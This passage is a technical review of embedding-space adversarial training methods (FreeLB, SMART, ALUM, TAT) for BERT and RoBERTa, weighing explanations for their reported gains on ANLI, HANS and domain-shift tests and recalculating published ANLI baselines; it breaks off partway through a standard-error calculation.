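# Does embedding-space adversarial training help language models on human-written adversarial and out-of-distribution tests?

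## How embedding-space adversarial training works

Embedding-space adversarial training trains a language model on slightly shifted copies of the vectors that represent words. At each training step, an algorithm searches for a tiny shift that raises the model's error, or changes its output, as much as possible, then adjusts the model so that the shift has less effect. Four versions appeared between 2019 and 2021: FreeLB, SMART, ALUM and targeted adversarial training (TAT). Each came from a team that included Microsoft researchers. The papers reported gains on standard language benchmarks and on harder tests, including text from unfamiliar fields and examples that people wrote to fool models.

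Adversarial training comes from image recognition, where small changes to pixels can make a classifier fail. Training on such altered images makes the classifier harder to fool but less accurate on unaltered ones. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) cites drops of as much as 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet. In language models, adversarial training instead raises accuracy on ordinary text. This made the method attractive, but it also makes gains on hard tests difficult to interpret, since a technique that improves a model in general tends to raise those scores too.

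### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the inference task

Most of the experiments use BERT or RoBERTa, two language models of the same design that are trained in two stages. Pretraining selects some of the words in a large body of text (15% for BERT), masks most of them, and trains the model to recover the originals. This requires no labelled data. RoBERTa was pretrained on 160GB of text and BERT on 13GB. Fine-tuning replaces the model's top layer with a small classifier and continues training on labelled examples of a single task. Labelled examples are often scarce and the model is very large, so it can fit them closely and still do badly on new ones. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) presents its method mainly as a remedy for this overfitting.

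The most important task here is natural language inference (NLI), in which a model predicts whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. For example, the premise "The lawyer who called the student left early" is neutral towards the hypothesis "The student left early", because it doesn't state whether the student left early. Every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, in the same order, so a model that has learned to treat shared words as a sign of entailment will get the pair wrong. The usual training set is MNLI, which has about 393,000 labelled pairs from several genres of English.

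Researchers use several kinds of test to evaluate a model beyond MNLI. ANLI consists of examples that people wrote over three rounds to fool a particular model. HANS consists of sentence pairs built from templates, much like the lawyer and student example, and shortcuts such as word overlap give the wrong answer on half of them. Experts make contrast sets by slightly editing test examples, usually so that the correct label changes, as it would if the hypothesis became "The lawyer left early". Domain-shift sets, such as the biomedical MedNLI, use the same task with text from a field that the fine-tuning data did not cover.

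### Why the method shifts vectors and leaves words alone

A language model splits text into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and looks up each one in a table that assigns it a vector, called its embedding. In BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, an embedding has 768 numbers. The table has rows for "lawyer" and "student" but nothing between them. However, everything the network computes after the lookup is a continuous function of the numbers in the embeddings, so one can move the vector for "lawyer" by a hundred-thousandth in some direction and measure how the prediction changes.

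The practical reason for working on the vectors is that words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by small amounts. Replacing "student" with "lawyer" in the example hypothesis changes the label from neutral to entailment. Zhu and colleagues point out that whether a replacement preserves the label depends on the context, and that it remains unclear how to guarantee this without asking people to check. Embedding-space training instead assumes that a small enough shift in the vectors leaves the label unchanged. Working on the vectors also lets the algorithm use gradients, which give the direction of steepest increase in the loss (the number that training tries to reduce), instead of trying out candidate words.

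The shifted vector no longer corresponds to any word. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016), by Takeru Miyato, Andrew Dai and Ian Goodfellow, brought the technique to text classification. Because perturbed embeddings are not text and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer, they did not intend their training as a defence against an adversary. They used it as a regulariser, a constraint that helps a model generalise. In the FreeLB work, Zhu and colleagues also set aside the security benefits and study generalisation. They describe their adversary as "strictly stronger" than one restricted to text, because it can make changes that no choice of words could produce. This is true of the directions in which it can move an embedding, but whether it can move one far enough to matter depends on the size of the permitted shift.

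### The two objectives

Write x for the embeddings of an input, y for its correct label, θ for the parameters of the model, f(x; θ) for the model's predicted probabilities and ℓ for the loss. Standard training looks for the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(f(x; θ), y). Adversarial training adds a shift δ and asks for good performance at the worst one:

minimise over θ: the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

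In the min-max objective, the inner maximisation finds the point within a ball of radius ε around the input where the loss is highest, and the outer minimisation updates the model to reduce the loss at that point. No formula gives the exact maximum for a deep network, so the algorithm approximates it by projected gradient ascent. It takes a step in the direction that increases the loss, moves the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats this K times.

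Virtual adversarial training (VAT) keeps the standard loss and adds a penalty:

minimise over θ: the average of [ ℓ(f(x; θ), y) + α · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D(f(x; θ), f(x + δ; θ)) ]

D measures how much the prediction changes when the input shifts, and α sets the weight of the penalty. The correct label y appears only in the ordinary loss. The penalty compares the model's predictions on the original and shifted inputs, so a model that is confidently wrong about the lawyer and the student incurs no penalty if it makes the same prediction at every nearby point. VAT's penalty therefore encourages consistency and can improve accuracy only indirectly.

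*Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), which introduced ALUM, found that VAT worked better than the min-max version, particularly when labels are noisy, as they are in pretraining. If the masked word was "early", filling in "late" or "angry" also produces a legitimate sentence, so it makes little sense to penalize the model more heavily for missing the original word. VAT avoids this problem because it penalizes inconsistent predictions instead.

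The measure D is usually a form of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q, the KL divergence is the sum of p·log(p/q) over the labels, and it is zero when the two are identical. Suppose the model gives the example pair probabilities of 0.70 for neutral, 0.20 for entailment and 0.10 for contradiction, and a shift changes them to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The divergence is about 0.027 with the original probabilities as P, and about 0.029 with P and Q swapped. SMART adds the two to get a symmetrised penalty of about 0.056.

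### One update in ALUM

ALUM is the simplest of the methods to follow step by step. For each training example, the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws a random starting shift δ, with each coordinate from a normal distribution of standard deviation 10⁻⁵.
2. It computes the model's predictions at x and at x + δ, takes the gradient of their divergence with respect to δ, multiplies the gradient by a step size of 10⁻³ and adds the result to δ.
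3. It projects δ back into the permitted region by clipping every coordinate to the range from −10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁵.
4. It computes the ordinary loss at x plus α times the divergence between the predictions at x and at the new x + δ, and updates θ to reduce the total.

The random start is necessary because at δ = 0 the two predictions coincide and the divergence is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and gives no direction to follow. Liu and colleagues use a single ascent step (K = 1) throughout, which is faster than taking more steps but approximates the worst shift less closely. They set α to 1 in fine-tuning and to 10 in pretraining, where they found a heavier penalty helped.

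ALUM differs from the other methods because it is used in pretraining. Liu and colleagues trained BERT for 500,000 steps in the standard way and for another 500,000 with the VAT penalty, a schedule they describe as curriculum learning. They also continued pretraining the finished RoBERTa model for 100,000 adversarial steps on 82GB of text. Either model can then be fine-tuned with or without adversarial training. In a comparison, an "ALUM" score may therefore reflect extra pretraining as well as the adversarial penalty.

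### How FreeLB, SMART and TAT differ

FreeLB uses the min-max objective with the correct label and normally takes two or three ascent steps. Each step uses a backward pass (the computation that produces gradients) to find out how to change δ, and the same pass can also produce the gradient for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these parameter gradients over all K points it visits and then updates the model once, whereas ordinary projected gradient training learns only from the final shift. In effect, each batch becomes K times larger, with every example appearing at several distances from its original position.

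FreeLB computes the parameter gradient at each step before moving the perturbation, so the average covers the random start and the first K − 1 improved positions. With K = 2, the setting for MNLI, half of the training signal comes from a random shift and half from a shift after one gradient step. Dropout switches off random units of the network during training, and FreeLB keeps the same units off throughout an update so that all the ascent steps attack the same network. On RTE, a small NLI task, this raised median accuracy over five runs from 87.1% to 88.1%, a difference no larger than the spread between runs.

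SMART uses the VAT penalty with the symmetrised divergence, a weight of 1, 3 or 5, and one ascent step. It adds a second penalty that has nothing to do with shifted inputs. Jiang and colleagues call this Bregman proximal point optimisation: at each update the model pays for changing its predictions, on unshifted data, relative to a running average of its own earlier versions. If L is the ordinary loss and R the VAT penalty, SMART minimises

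L(θ) + λ·R(θ) + μ·(average divergence between the predictions of θ and those of the averaged earlier model)

with μ = 1. The averaging is slow: each new version contributes 1% during the first tenth of training and 0.1% after that. The term discourages abrupt updates and so helps to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. A gain from SMART is therefore a gain from two devices, only one of them adversarial. Liu and colleagues dropped the proximal term from ALUM because it costs training time and their two-stage schedule made it largely unnecessary.

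TAT changes the direction of the search. Pereira, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding*, observed that models make some mistakes much more often than others. After standard fine-tuning on MNLI, for instance, BERT mislabels entailments and contradictions as neutral more often than it mistakes one for the other. TAT counts how often the model confuses each correct label with each wrong one. For every example, it draws a wrong label at random, in proportion to those counts, and shifts the embeddings to push the model's prediction towards that label. It then updates the model as VAT does. Because the search compares the prediction with a fixed wrong label instead of the model's own output, its gradient is not zero at the starting point.

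### What the training costs

The extra computation comes from additional passes through the network. A standard update needs one forward pass, which produces the predictions, and one backward pass. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, count a backward pass as two forward passes, so a standard update equals three forward passes. The compute figures in the table apply that convention to the steps in each published algorithm.

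| Method | What the search for a shift does | Limit on the shift | Ascent steps | Passes per update (forward, backward) | Cost relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | No search | None | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| FreeLB | Raises the loss on the correct label | 0.15 to 0.6 over the whole input, on eight benchmark tasks | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 of each | 2 to 3 |
| SMART | Raises the divergence between predictions | 10⁻⁵ per coordinate | 1 | 4, 2 | 2.7 |
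| ALUM | Raises the divergence between predictions | 10⁻⁵ per coordinate | 1 | 3, 2 | 2.3 |
| TAT | Lowers the loss on a sampled wrong label | 10⁻⁵ per coordinate | 1 | 3, 2 | 2.3 |

Published estimates of training time vary more than the algorithms do. Pereira and colleagues estimate that TAT takes roughly twice as long as standard training and call FreeLB "significantly slower" because it typically needs two to five steps. At two steps, though, FreeLB needs no more passes than TAT. Aghajanyan and colleagues count one more pass for FreeLB than it has ascent steps, but its algorithm does not contain that extra pass. Liu and colleagues write that an adversarial pretraining step takes about 1.5 times longer than a standard one. In their own comparison, however, a standard BERT run of 1.6 million steps took about as long as 500,000 standard steps followed by 500,000 adversarial ones. This implies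 that an adversarial step took about 2.2 times as long as a standard one, which fits the count of passes. Pretraining BERT with ALUM took ten days on a machine with 16 graphics processors.

Some variants need less computation. R3F, from Aghajanyan and colleagues, replaces the search with random noise and takes the equivalent of four forward passes, about a third more than standard training. *ARCH* (2021) stores the shifts it finds and reuses them for several rounds of training. It reports saving about 70% of the computing time of SMART and FreeLB on a German–English translation task. A saving that large is possible only over a version that takes several ascent steps. SMART takes only one in fine-tuning, so reusing shifts would save much less there.

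### How small the shifts are

SMART, ALUM and TAT all limit each coordinate of the shift to 10⁻⁵. The longest shift that this allows for one token has every coordinate at its limit. In 768 dimensions its length is

√768 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 27.7 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁴

SMART should come close to this maximum. It divides the gradient by its largest entry and multiplies the result by the step size of 10⁻³, so the step for the coordinate with the largest gradient is a hundred times the limit. Any coordinate whose gradient is more than about 2% of the largest ends up at the limit.

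For comparison, *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) measured the distances between BERT's word embeddings. The average distance to the three nearest neighbours is 0.77 for the hundred most frequent words and 1.30 for the rarest group examined. Even the smaller figure is about 2,800 times the longest possible shift. These are averages, and some pairs of words may be closer, but a pair would have to be thousands of times closer than usual for one word to fall inside the other's ball, so for practical purposes the ball around "student" contains no other word.

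FreeLB's limits are numerically much larger, but they apply to the whole input at once. For MNLI the limit is 0.2. If a premise and hypothesis together have 40 tokens and the shift spreads evenly, each token moves by about 0.03. Over the same 40 tokens in RoBERTa-large, whose embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, the limit of 10⁻⁵ per coordinate allows a total shift of about 0.002, so FreeLB's largest total shift is roughly a hundred times as large. Even that seems too small to reach another word's embedding. A shift of 0.2 applied to a single token would cover about a quarter of the 0.77 distance that Li and colleagues report, though their figure is for BERT, and RoBERTa's embeddings may be spaced differently.

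The small limit also makes it unclear how much the VAT penalty can influence training. Near zero, a KL divergence grows with the square of the shift. The square of 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ is about 8 × 10⁻⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻⁶ when summed over 40 tokens. The penalty is roughly that total times the curvature, which is how sharply the model's predictions respond to movement in the chosen direction. Unless the curvature is very large, the penalty is tiny compared with an ordinary loss of a few tenths. ALUM's search has a related problem because its printed algorithm, unlike SMART's, does not rescale the gradient, which is only about 10⁻⁵ times the curvature near the starting point. Multiplied by the step size, this gradient moves the shift noticeably away from its random start only if the curvature is on the order of a thousand.

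Working code may not follow the printed algorithms, which could resolve the puzzle. *smart pytorch* (Schneider, 2022), an independent implementation of SMART, divides the shift by its own largest coordinate instead of clipping it at a small limit. The largest coordinate therefore ends up close to 1, and the parameter documented as the noise limit is only a small number added to the divisor. In 768 dimensions, such a shift has a length between 1 and 28. The package applies it to the output of the whole embedding layer, which has a different scale from the word table that Li and colleagues measured, so their distances do not apply here. The published SMART scores also came from different code. Still, two programs with the same name can differ in the size of the shift by a factor of thousands or more, and the conclusion that the ball contains no other words applies to the algorithms as printed.

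Some direct evidence suggests that the training can, as intended, reduce how much the loss rises close to an input. Zhu and colleagues took test examples that all of their models classified correctly and used 2,000 ascent steps to find the largest increase in loss near each one. On MRPC, a paraphrase task, the median increase was 0.0102 after standard fine-tuning and 0.0036 after FreeLB. On CoLA, a test of grammatical acceptability, the medians were 0.00061 and 0.00014. Ordinary projected gradient training had the opposite effect on CoLA, raising the median to 0.0128. The increases varied greatly between examples in every condition.

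A person trying to fool a model makes much larger changes. Changing "student" to "lawyer", or rewriting the premise so that the relative clause misleads, moves the input by at least the distance between two word embeddings, and such edits usually change many words. None of the published perturbation limits in these four methods is large enough to reach another word's embedding, so the training objectives don't guarantee robustness to such edits. Liu and colleagues hypothesise that embedding perturbations may still help a model generalise indirectly, because they may stay closer to the patterns of natural data than arbitrary input changes would. They leave the theoretical analysis to future work.

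## Three readings of the reported gains

Shifts this small cannot reproduce a change of wording, so something else must explain the higher scores on ANLI and HANS. Embedding-space training may make a model more robust in general, or it may just be a better way to fine-tune. The method may also have little effect, with the scores depending instead on what the model learned in pretraining and whether its training data included adversarial examples.

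Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "robustness". Zhu and colleagues use it to mean that small changes to an input's embedding raise the loss only slightly, Liu and colleagues to mean accuracy on datasets built to make models fail, and studies of domain shift to mean accuracy on text from a new source. A model can have any one of these properties without the others.

### Resistance to adversaries

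Liu and colleagues make the most explicit claim, that adversarial pretraining improves both generalisation and robustness. They start from an experiment in which replacing a few words cut a BERT model's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 95.6% to 6.8%. They then use ordinary benchmarks such as MNLI to measure generalisation and three others to measure robustness to attack. The three are ANLI; adversarial SQuAD, which adds distracting sentences to the passages of a reading test; and HellaSwag, which asks for the right ending to a short description, with machine-written wrong endings that proved hard for earlier models. ALUM raised scores on all three.

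Jiang and colleagues likewise present SMART's gain on ANLI as robustness to adversarial attack. They relate their penalty to a measure from the robust statistics of the 1960s of how much an estimate depends on the value of a single data point. Pereira and colleagues are more cautious. They write that adversarial training in general makes models more robust, but they describe TAT's gains on HANS and MedNLI as better generalisation to new domains.

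The case for this reading is that the gains appear on ANLI and HANS. ANLI's writers and HANS's templates exploit weaknesses such as a reliance on shared words. If training makes predictions less sensitive to superficial features, it should help most on tests that target such weaknesses. Longer training does not explain ALUM's gains over BERT, because Liu and colleagues trained a standard BERT for about as long and it still scored lower on all three adversarial datasets.

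Liu and colleagues offer two hypotheses about why language models might escape the trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy seen in image recognition.

One is that unlabelled data removes it. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed that adding correctly labelled examples can make a model less accurate. Suppose each input has two numbers, the correct output is the first number, and both numbers are zero in all the training data. A linear model that fits the data with the smallest possible weights will give both numbers a weight of 0. If we then add a correctly labelled example in which both numbers are 1, the smallest weights that fit are 0.5 and 0.5, so the model starts to use a number it should ignore. If the first number has a variance of 1 in the test data and the second has a variance of 10, the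 average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

More data about typical inputs corrects this, even without human labels. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), by the same group, describes robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels extra inputs and the robust model also learns from those labels. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression this method achieves the best possible robust error without raising ordinary error. On CIFAR-10 images, it reduced both kinds of error compared with ordinary adversarial training.

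ALUM only loosely resembles robust self-training. It learns to predict missing words in unlabelled text, whereas robust self-training labels inputs for the task under test. A more serious difficulty is that FreeLB and SMART raise ordinary accuracy even though they apply their shifts only to labelled examples, so the trade-off was already absent without adversarial pretraining. Ordinary pretraining on unlabelled text may have removed it, but in that case the adversarial part of ALUM's pretraining was not needed to do so.

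The other hypothesis is that shifting embeddings produces more realistic inputs than arbitrary changes would. It comes from work on images by Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. Realistic images occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel values, and they call this part the manifold. They found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold almost at a right angle, for instance by altering background pixels that never vary in real data. They also built adversarial examples that stay on the manifold, by changing the numerical code that an image generator turns into an image. These looked like meaningful edits, such as a handwritten 8 without its tail. Training on them improved generalisation, and Stutz and colleagues conclude that "on-manifold robustness is essentially generalization".

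This suits ANLI well. A hypothesis that a person wrote to fool a model, and whose label other people confirmed, is a realistic input that the model gets wrong. Embedding shifts are less clearly realistic in this sense. The image generator turns every altered code into a picture that people can inspect, but a slightly shifted vector for "student" corresponds to no word, so nobody can judge whether it looks natural.

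### Better fine-tuning

On this reading, the method limits overfitting, which raises scores on hard and easy tests alike. Jiang and colleagues make much of this argument themselves. BERT-base has 110 million parameters, while RTE has only about 2,500 training examples. Requiring the model's predictions to stay nearly constant around each example rules out the most erratic ways of fitting so few examples. SMART's gains were largest on small datasets such as RTE, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to less overfitting. On this reading, the search for a bad shift finds where the model is least smooth, and it doesn't have to resemble anything an attacker would do.

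Zhu and colleagues, who presented FreeLB as a way to improve generalisation, also cite a proof that if a learning method is invariant to T transformations of its input, its generalisation error may be smaller by a factor of up to √T. FreeLB usually visits two or three points around each example, so the factor would be at most about 1.4 or 1.7. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the training encourages invariance but doesn't guarantee it.

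Aghajanyan and colleagues describe the problem as "representational collapse", in which fine-tuning discards general knowledge from pretraining and keeps what the immediate task needs. To measure it, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on film-review sentiment, froze the network, and trained only a new top layer for each of six other tasks. Standard fine-tuning left the least useful representations. SMART did better, and their own noise-based methods did better still. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) also lists FreeLB and SMART among the methods that implicitly counter collapse.

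If this is all the method does, it could raise accuracy without making a model harder to attack. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) found roughly that pattern in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*. They trained BERT on film reviews in several ways and attacked it with four programs that replace words. Embedding-space training with the min-max objective gave the highest accuracy on ordinary reviews. On IMDB reviews, the attacks succeeded on average 66.2% of the time against this model and 63.8% against standard BERT. On a set of shorter reviews, the rates were 60.5% and 62.0%. Training on actual word replacements gave more protection but lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews.

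These results are evidence against a general claim of robustness, but they do not show whether embedding-space training helps on ANLI, whose writers could do far more than swap words. The training also did not always improve generalisation, since the VAT version did worse than standard BERT in one of the two tests on reviews from an unfamiliar source.

Some evidence fits either account. Jiang and colleagues found larger gains on MNLI pairs that human annotators disagreed about, and so did Pereira and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues call this robustness to ambiguity, but a model that overfits less should also handle unclear cases better.

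### Pretraining and training data

Training on small shifts around a sentence can make a model's predictions more stable, but it does not teach the model facts it lacks. In *Adversarial NLI*, the paper that introduced ANLI, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) analysed 500 examples from each round and found that on average 58% called for outside knowledge or additional facts. An example might depend on knowing that Rwanda has no coast.

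Nie and colleagues argue that training on more "normal NLI" data would not make a model robust to attack, but that training on examples written to fool models does. When they replaced part of the ordinary training data with the same number of these examples, RoBERTa's accuracy on round 1 rose from 45.1% to 72.6%. They also call this "adversarial training", although it uses new sentences and doesn't shift embedding vectors. They suggest that BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet have different weaknesses because their pretraining data differed.

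Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) make the corresponding argument for text from new domains in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. They compared 13 models on seven datasets, testing each on text that differed in style, topic or vocabulary from its training data. Pretrained models such as BERT usually lost much less accuracy than older kinds of network. RoBERTa was more robust than BERT-large, and one of the main differences is that RoBERTa was trained on more data.

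Hendrycks and colleagues reject the idea that pretrained models are more robust just because they are more accurate, calling it a "flawed explanation". The amount of data does not fully explain the robustness either, since BERT learned from about 3 billion tokens and GloVe, an older set of word vectors, from about 840 billion. The researchers suggest that the diversity of the data and the pretraining task may also matter. Larger versions of BERT and its variant ALBERT did not show a smaller drop in performance on new text.

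Neither group was writing about embedding-space training, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out adversarial examples because they thought these were often far from real-world use. Their findings still suggest where to look for the main causes of a high score. They also raise a question about ANLI, because the SMART and ALUM models in those comparisons had trained on ANLI's own training set. The adversarial method may have helped the models learn more from those examples without making them better at handling unfamiliar tricks.

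### What each reading predicts

The three readings imply different answers to five questions.

| Question | Resistance to adversaries | Better fine-tuning | Pretraining and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the gain against a matched baseline? | Substantial on adversarial tests, more than on ordinary ones | Moderate on all tests, larger when training data is scarce | Small beside the effect of better pretraining or adversarial examples |
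| Does it appear without adversarial training data? | Yes | Yes, in line with ordinary accuracy | Hardly at all on ANLI |
| Does it exceed what in-distribution accuracy predicts? | Yes | No | No, though better pretraining may bring such an excess |
| Does random noise do as well? | No, the search for a bad shift matters | Probably | Perhaps, since neither should add much |
| Does it survive in larger models? | Yes, while people can still fool them | Only if they still overfit | It shrinks as pretraining improves |

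A matched baseline uses the same pretrained model, training data and amount of tuning, so that only the adversarial method differs. Even against such a baseline, a larger gain on a hard test is weak evidence of resistance to adversaries. A method that removes one error in ten on both an ordinary and a hard test might raise the first score from 90% to 91% and the second from 50% to 55%. The second gain is five times as large in percentage points, although the method removes the same share of errors on each test. It therefore matters whether accuracy on the hard test rises by more than the score on the ordinary test would predict.

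Pereira and colleagues trained on MNLI alone before testing on HANS, so their gain on HANS cannot come from training on similar trick examples. A gain on ANLI would rule out that explanation only if the model had been trained on ordinary data and then tested on the human-written examples.

The test with random noise mainly helps show whether the gains come from resistance to adversaries or from better fine-tuning. If noise of the same size works equally well, the worst-case search is unnecessary, and so is any explanation that depends on it. If the search works better, that alone would not show that the model resists human adversaries, because the shifts it finds could simply be more efficient regularisers.

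The effect of adversarial training is hardest to predict for larger models. They have more capacity to overfit a small dataset, so regularisation should help them more, but better pretraining may also make their fine-tuning more stable. Either resistance to adversaries or better fine-tuning could therefore explain a gain that persists in a large model. If the gain disappears, the easiest explanation is that the larger model had already learned what the smaller one lacked.

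### Where the readings are compatible

Liu and colleagues suggest that embedding shifts stay close to realistic inputs. If they do, making a model resistant to adversaries is largely the same as fine-tuning it better. Human-written adversarial examples would then be ordinary generalisation errors that someone had deliberately looked for, and any method that reduced such errors would make a model harder to fool. The two accounts would still differ on whether adversarial training gives extra protection against people who adapt to the model.

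The gains could come from better fine-tuning and still depend heavily on pretraining. SMART's proximal term and the methods of Aghajanyan and colleagues are meant to preserve what a model learned in pretraining, so their value depends on how much it learned. Such methods could improve scores on unfamiliar text by protecting that knowledge, without adding any. ALUM combines fine-tuning and pretraining differently, by changing pretraining itself.

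Different explanations may also hold for different tests. Smoother predictions might help on HANS by making a model rely less on word overlap, but they might do little for an ANLI example that depends on a fact about Rwanda.

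## The size of the gain on ANLI

Jiang and colleagues report that SMART raises RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the ANLI test by 7.4 percentage points, and Liu and colleagues report 7.3 points for ALUM. Both figures are too high, because they compare the new model's accuracy on the whole test with RoBERTa's accuracy on a harder part of it. On the whole test, each gain is about two points, which could be due to chance.

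### How people wrote the examples

Nie and colleagues hired workers through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker received a premise of several sentences and a target label, and had to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that a model would misclassify. After each attempt, the worker saw the model's probability for each label and could use this to plan the next attempt. Workers had up to five attempts per premise in the first round and up to ten in later rounds.

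One premise, for example, defines a melee weapon as a weapon for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. The writer's hypothesis was that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat. This contradicts the premise, but the model predicted entailment.

When a hypothesis fooled the model, two other people checked its label. If both agreed with the writer, the example counted as valid. If they disagreed, a third person broke the tie, and Nie and colleagues discarded examples whose labels remained in dispute. Writers earned a bonus for each hypothesis that fooled the model and passed this check.

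In round 1, the writers faced BERT-large, fine-tuned on MNLI and on SNLI, an older inference dataset whose premises are image captions. In round 2, they faced RoBERTa-large, also trained on the round 1 examples and an inference version of FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Nie and colleagues trained several copies of this model from different random seeds and picked one at random for each turn, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. For round 3, Nie and colleagues added the round 2 examples to the training data and drew premises from more kinds of text.

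| Round | Model in the loop | Source of premises | Training examples | Test examples | Hypotheses that fooled the model and passed the check | Average attempts per premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | BERT-large | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 1,000 | 18.2% | 3.4 |
| R2 | RoBERTa-large, several copies | Wikipedia | 45,360 | 1,000 | 8.0% | 6.4 |
| R3 | RoBERTa-large, several copies | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides | 100,459 | 1,200 | 8.6% | 6.4 |

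The test sets contain only hypotheses that fooled the model and passed the check, so the BERT model from round 1 scores zero on the round 1 test. The three labels are equally common, so guessing gives about 33%. Each round also has a development set of the same size as its test set, for choosing between versions of a model. The training sets are less clean because they include hypotheses that the model classified correctly, whose labels nobody checked.

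### The wrong baseline

Nie and colleagues had some annotators write examples only for the test set, so that a model could not benefit from learning those annotators' writing habits during training. They report accuracy on these examples, called ANLI-E, separately. After fine-tuning on ANLI, MNLI, SNLI and FEVER, RoBERTa-large scored 53.7% on the whole test set and 49.7% on ANLI-E.

In their comparison with ALUM, Liu and colleagues list the 53.7% and RoBERTa's test scores for the three rounds as development scores. They give 49.7% as RoBERTa's test score and leave the individual rounds blank, noting that Nie and colleagues did not report them. ALUM's test score of 57.0% covers all 3,200 examples, and the reported gain of 7.3 points is the difference between that score and 49.7%. Jiang and colleagues list the baseline the same way, so SMART's gain, from 49.7% to 57.1%, comes to 7.4 points.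 The error also affects the comparison with XLNet, another pretrained model. Liu and colleagues put ALUM 5.0 points ahead, but XLNet scored 55.1% on the whole test, so the lead is 1.9 points.

The substitution matters because models trained on ANLI do worse on ANLI-E than on the whole test. After such training, BERT-large scored 49.3% on the whole test and 44.2% on ANLI-E. With training only on SNLI and MNLI, the two scores were almost the same, at 19.8% and 19.9% for BERT and 31.1% and 31.4% for RoBERTa, so the ANLI-E examples do not seem to be inherently harder. More likely, models trained on ANLI do better on the rest of the test because they have seen other examples by the same writers. The drops on ANLI-E after ANLI training are larger than any gain from FreeLB, SMART or ALUM on the whole test, although Nie and colleagues call the drops negligible.

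### A second discrepancy

The score of 53.7% also appears to be wrong. Nie and colleagues give RoBERTa's accuracy as 73.8% on round 1, 48.9% on round 2 and 44.4% on round 3. Weighting these by the number of test examples gives

(1,000 × 73.8 + 1,000 × 48.9 + 1,200 × 44.4) / 3,200 ≈ 55.0

The same calculation reproduces the published total for each of the other ten models in the main comparison. For instance, XLNet's scores of 67.6%, 50.7% and 48.3% give the published 55.1%. Rounding could change the result by at most 0.05 points. For 53.7% to be correct, the round 3 score would have to be about 41.0% instead of 44.4%, or the score for one of the other rounds would have to be wrong by about four points.

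Nie and colleagues repeat the same three scores in a later comparison of training sets, which suggests that the mistake is in the total, although they may have copied the scores. Their paper does not explain the difference. The 55.0% figure is a recalculation from their scores, not a published result, but it is probably the better baseline.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, compared several of the methods on ANLI using the same four training datasets. They correctly treated 53.7% as a test score, although they repeated the doubtful total. They ran FreeLB themselves but took the results for SMART and ALUM from the original papers, because adversarial training takes a lot of computation. They also reported a genuine development score for standard RoBERTa, 55.5%, which the earlier comparisons lacked.

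| Method, on RoBERTa-large | Test accuracy | Gain over 53.7% | Gain over 55.0% | Development accuracy | Gain over 55.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | 56.2% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 55.3% | −0.2 |
| SMART | 57.1% | 3.4 | 2.1 | 57.1% | 1.6 |
| ALUM | 57.0% | 3.3 | 2.0 | 57.7% | 2.2 |
| InfoBERT | 57.3% | 3.6 | 2.3 | 56.9% | 1.4 |
| InfoBERT with FreeLB | 58.3% | 4.6 | 3.3 | 58.3% | 2.8 |

The development scores support the smaller estimates. SMART and ALUM gain about two points on both sets of examples, whereas FreeLB gains 1.2 points on one and loses 0.2 on the other. On BERT-large, FreeLB improved accuracy by 1.1 points on the development set and 0.9 on the test set. FreeLB therefore probably improves ANLI accuracy by no more than about a point.

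Liu and colleagues also pretrained a model with ALUM and then fine-tuned it with SMART. On the development set, this combination scored 1.1 points higher than ALUM alone. They report a gain of 5.1 points over RoBERTa, but they again compared a development score with RoBERTa's test score of 53.7%. Against RoBERTa's development score of 55.5%, the gain is 3.3 points.

Wang and colleagues' InfoBERT adds two other penalties to fine-tuning. One limits how much information the model's representation of each word keeps about the exact word. The other ties the representation of the whole sentence to selected words, excluding those whose embeddings affect the loss most or hardly at all. The method computes a gradient to rank the words, but in its standard form it never trains on shifted embeddings. It still does as well on the ANLI test as SMART and ALUM, so a gain of two points does not require such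 training.

### How precise the comparison is

A model's accuracy on 3,200 examples is an estimate of its accuracy on all the examples that the same writers might have produced. If the true accuracy is about 56%, the standard error of the estimate is

√(0.56 × 0.44 / 3,200) ≈ 0.0088

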